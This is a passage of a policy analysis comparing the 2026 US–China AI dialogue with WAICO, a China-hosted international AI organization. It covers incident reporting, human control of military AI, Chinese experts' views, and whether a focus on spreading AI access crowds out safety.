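Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to end the freeze. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would launch an AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, later wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were scant. He recalled that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated disputes.

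The first meeting of the new dialogue was in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. The US government also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government appears to have published rules on which incidents the channel covers or how quickly each side must report them.

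The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account states the general principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If he is right, this would be the most important result of the meeting, but his statement is the only evidence for it so far. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

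The table compares these talks with WAICO on what a safety body needs.

| Requirement | WAICO | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|
| Home states of the leading developers | China only | Both |
| Access to models before release | None announced | None announced |
| Incident reporting | None announced | A channel, announced in September 2026 |
| A way to check compliance | None announced | None announced |

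The bilateral talks are ahead mainly because they involve the right two governments. Opinions differ on how much the talks can achieve. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire said that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials saw a benefit even without an agreement, because the talks could show Washington how advanced Chinese AI is and where it is vulnerable.

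An agreement to slow AI development seems unlikely in either forum. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

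Rivals can reach more modest agreements. Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that came close to each other. The two navies could see the use of common signals without trusting each other. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, WAICO could help countries such as Indonesia or Kenya adopt it, which the bilateral talks have no obvious way to do.

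### What Chinese safety experts expect

Chinese specialists do not seem to expect WAICO to become the main international body for AI safety. A week after its launch, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy released a podcast about it, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, spoke with Yao Xu of Fudan University and George Chen, a former Meta executive. Their topics included China's growing attention to safety and whether the United States and China could cooperate within WAICO. The podcast's published introduction presents WAICO mainly as a way to give the Global South training and a stronger voice.

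Other Chinese experts have looked to the UN for safety rules. After Li proposed WAICO, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference suggested a UN-centered framework for the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. At WAIC in 2026, several people told Graylin without prompting that they would support an international safety evaluation standard like the IAEA's, possibly linked to the UN. Graylin considers this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he found there.

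China has a separate organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association, for dealing with foreign safety institutes. In 2025, AI Frontiers described it as mainly representing China in international discussions and not yet equipped to do much testing or research of its own.

WAICO could still draw on Chinese institutions that do technical work. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published a detailed framework for managing the risks of advanced models. Concordia also tests models independently. According to its *AI Safety in China*, its measures of risk had risen severalfold by August 2026, as several models crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A WAICO working group could start by publishing such results in languages that members'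 officials read.

How far WAICO goes will depend heavily on the Chinese government's view of the danger, which has been changing. Before Xi's speech, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging the risk, according to Concordia. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a new Chinese safety framework also warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating" trend. But policymakers still largely regard AI as powerful and governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, which treat safety mostly as regulatory compliance.

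### Whether access will crowd out safety

An organization that exists to spread AI may neglect its dangers. None of WAICO's three announced priorities is safety.

The membership rules may reinforce this. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, governments and other groups made more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. WAICO's treaty gives non-government groups no role, so the groups most likely to raise safety will be absent when its members set their priorities.

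Spreading the technology can also add to the danger. Schaefer points out that the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more powerful. A model that helps a Zambian bank find flaws in its software may also help a thief find them. WAICO would have to warn members about products that China, its host, wants them to use. That would be awkward, especially because WAICO is likely to depend on China for money.

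The opposite view is that countries accept safety rules more readily when they also gain something from the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with nuclear power and medicine. The IAEA carries out the inspections and provides much of the help. Lu makes a related argument that as China's models improve, its leaders have more reason to show foreign governments that China shares their safety concerns, particularly in countries where it wants those models to sell.

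China has not announced any safety conditions for the training places, weather system and application centers that Xi offered, and countries outside WAICO can receive them too. WAICO's members could set safety conditions themselves. For example, all 38 governments could agree to buy only models that had passed a shared test of whether they help people make biological weapons. Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to pass it, since a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, according to Graylin. The rule would have less effect on models that people download for free, and none on a dangerous system that a company uses only internally.

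That leaves misuse as the danger WAICO is best placed to reduce. Graylin thinks Chinese officials are more likely to cooperate on stopping people from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than on preventing AI from escaping control. Small members could contribute directly. For example, a hospital in Vientiane can fix a flaw in its software whether or not Laos has an AI industry, if somebody warns it in time and has trained its staff to make the repair.
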